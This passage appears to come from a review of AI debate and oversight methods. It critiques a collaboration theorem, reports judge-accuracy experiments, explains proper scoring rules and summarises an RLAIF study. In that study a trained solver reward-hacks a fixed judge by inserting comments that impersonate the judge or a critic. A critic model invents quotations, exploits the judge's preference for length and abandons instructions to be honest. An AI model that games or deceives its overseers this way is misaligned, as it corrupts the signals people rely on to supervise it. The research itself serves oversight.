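The theorem assumes that at least one advocate is more capable than the judge and that both are reasonably calibrated. It also assumes that the judge almost always accepts an answer the advocates agree on and nearly always picks one of their two answers if they still disagree. If they still disagree and the judge has no ability of its own, the theorem assumes it is right half the time. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the advocates generally follow their instructions and reason reliably.

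For a judge with a q of 50%, collaboration is better whenever the advocates agree on the right answer more often than on the wrong one. The proof is meant to guarantee this with a calibration score, β, which is the mean squared difference between an advocate's probability for the correct answer and its actual choice (1 if it chose that answer, 0 if it didn't). The claimed bound is that an advocate is wrong at most 4β of the time.

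That step is mistaken. An advocate that is certain of a wrong answer gives the correct one a probability of 0 and doesn't choose it, so its β is 0 even if the advocate is always wrong. The limit holds if β instead uses the advocate's confidence in the answer it chose, and that confidence is at least 50%. The proof then guarantees that both advocates are right at least 1 − 8β of the time, which is more than half only if β is below 0.0625. In the experiments, the reported scores average between 0.24 and 0.27 for each advocate, so even the corrected theorem doesn't guarantee any level of accuracy for them.

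The experiments are better evidence for the method. Jiang and colleagues used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which exactly one of two models was right. They tested two pairs of advocates with two weak judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, on three sets of questions. The table shows average accuracy over the 12 combinations.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
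| Judge reads both advocates' separate arguments | 57.0% |
| Collaboration | 62.1% |
| Stronger advocate's original answer | 64.6% |

Collaboration beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations, and the difference was statistically clear in eight. Collaboration still did slightly worse than taking the stronger advocate's original answer, although a developer wouldn't always know which advocate was stronger. When the advocates were GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, reading their separate arguments also worked better than collaboration, by 59.3% to 56.5%.

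The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, contributed very little. It accepted 605 of the 607 answers that the advocates agreed on, and more than a third of those answers were wrong. When Jiang and colleagues tried stronger judges, debate did about three points better than collaboration, perhaps because these judges could learn from the arguments themselves.

Collaboration therefore seems best suited to advocates that are honest but sometimes mistaken. If two advocates agreed on a lie, a judge that accepts nearly every agreement would probably accept it. This makes collaboration a doubtful choice for supervising AI systems that might be deceptive, which is the purpose debate was originally proposed for.

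### Training a judge on known outcomes

A developer can also improve the judge by training it on questions with known answers. The simplest reward is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for an incorrect one. This trains the judge to pick the more likely answer, but not to return a useful probability.

For accurate probabilities, the developer needs a proper scoring rule, which is a rule that gives the judge its best expected score when it states what it believes. The Brier score is one. If a claim's true chance is π and the judge states p, its expected score is:

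π(1 − p)² + (1 − π)p² = (p − π)² + π(1 − π)

The last term doesn't depend on the judge's answer, so the score is lowest when p equals π. Squaring the error is essential. If the penalty were the plain distance between the probability and the outcome, training would teach the judge to exaggerate. For example, when the chance of approval is 26%, a judge that says 26% would have an expected penalty of 0.38, but one that says 0% would have 0.26.

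The logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome, is also proper and penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. A judge that assigns 99% probability to a false claim gets a logarithmic penalty of 4.6, twice the penalty for assigning 90%. The corresponding Brier penalties are 0.98 and 0.81.

A proper scoring rule rewards the right probability regardless of the judge's reasons, so a trained judge may still misreport which evidence mattered. Freedman and colleagues saw a similar problem when they trained a model through an argument graph's formula. Training also requires questions with known answers, but researchers proposed debate for questions whose answers nobody can check. A developer can train the judge on the first kind of question and use it on the second, but its calibration may not carry over.

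### Training advocates against a fixed judge

The judge's record can also become misleading if the advocates change, as *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) showed. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model's judgments supply the reward. Kenton and colleagues trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve mathematics problems. Its reward was the share of eight votes it won from a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. They knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

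Without an opponent, the model learned to exploit the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell and the judge's verdicts became less correlated with the correct answers. The model began to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, doing so in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training and in almost all of them by 60%.

Kenton and colleagues then trained the same model to act as a critic too. If the solver won a share r of the votes, the critic received 1 − r. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak instead of falling. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the reward came directly from correct answers. The gain at the peak is small, but avoiding the later decline could matter more, because a developer without correct answers wouldn't know when to stop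 training.

The critic could exploit the judge as well. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and the judge often believed them. A rebuttal from the solver partly made up for the weaker judge.

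Instructions to be honest had little lasting effect. One version of the prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions. The critic often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because agreeing brought no reward. The rewards also overrode instructions to be dishonest. Solvers told to give wrong answers learned to ignore the prompt and solve the problems, since correct answers were the easier way to win votes.

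Kenton and colleagues also used correct answers to train the critic in two other ways. When they rewarded it for judging solutions itself, it learned to judge them accurately. When they rewarded it for convincing the fixed judge of the truth, it improved only slowly, possibly because the judge was too inconsistent or too hard to persuade. These results suggest that a developer with a limited number of questions with known answers should use them to train the judge before training advocates to persuade it.

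The developer should keep some of those questions out of training. A rising reward can mean that the advocates are getting better or that they have found a weakness in the judge, and the developer can tell which only by using questions with known answers. The developer should test the judge on new arguments from the current advocates throughout training, and retrain it or stop when its accuracy starts to fall.
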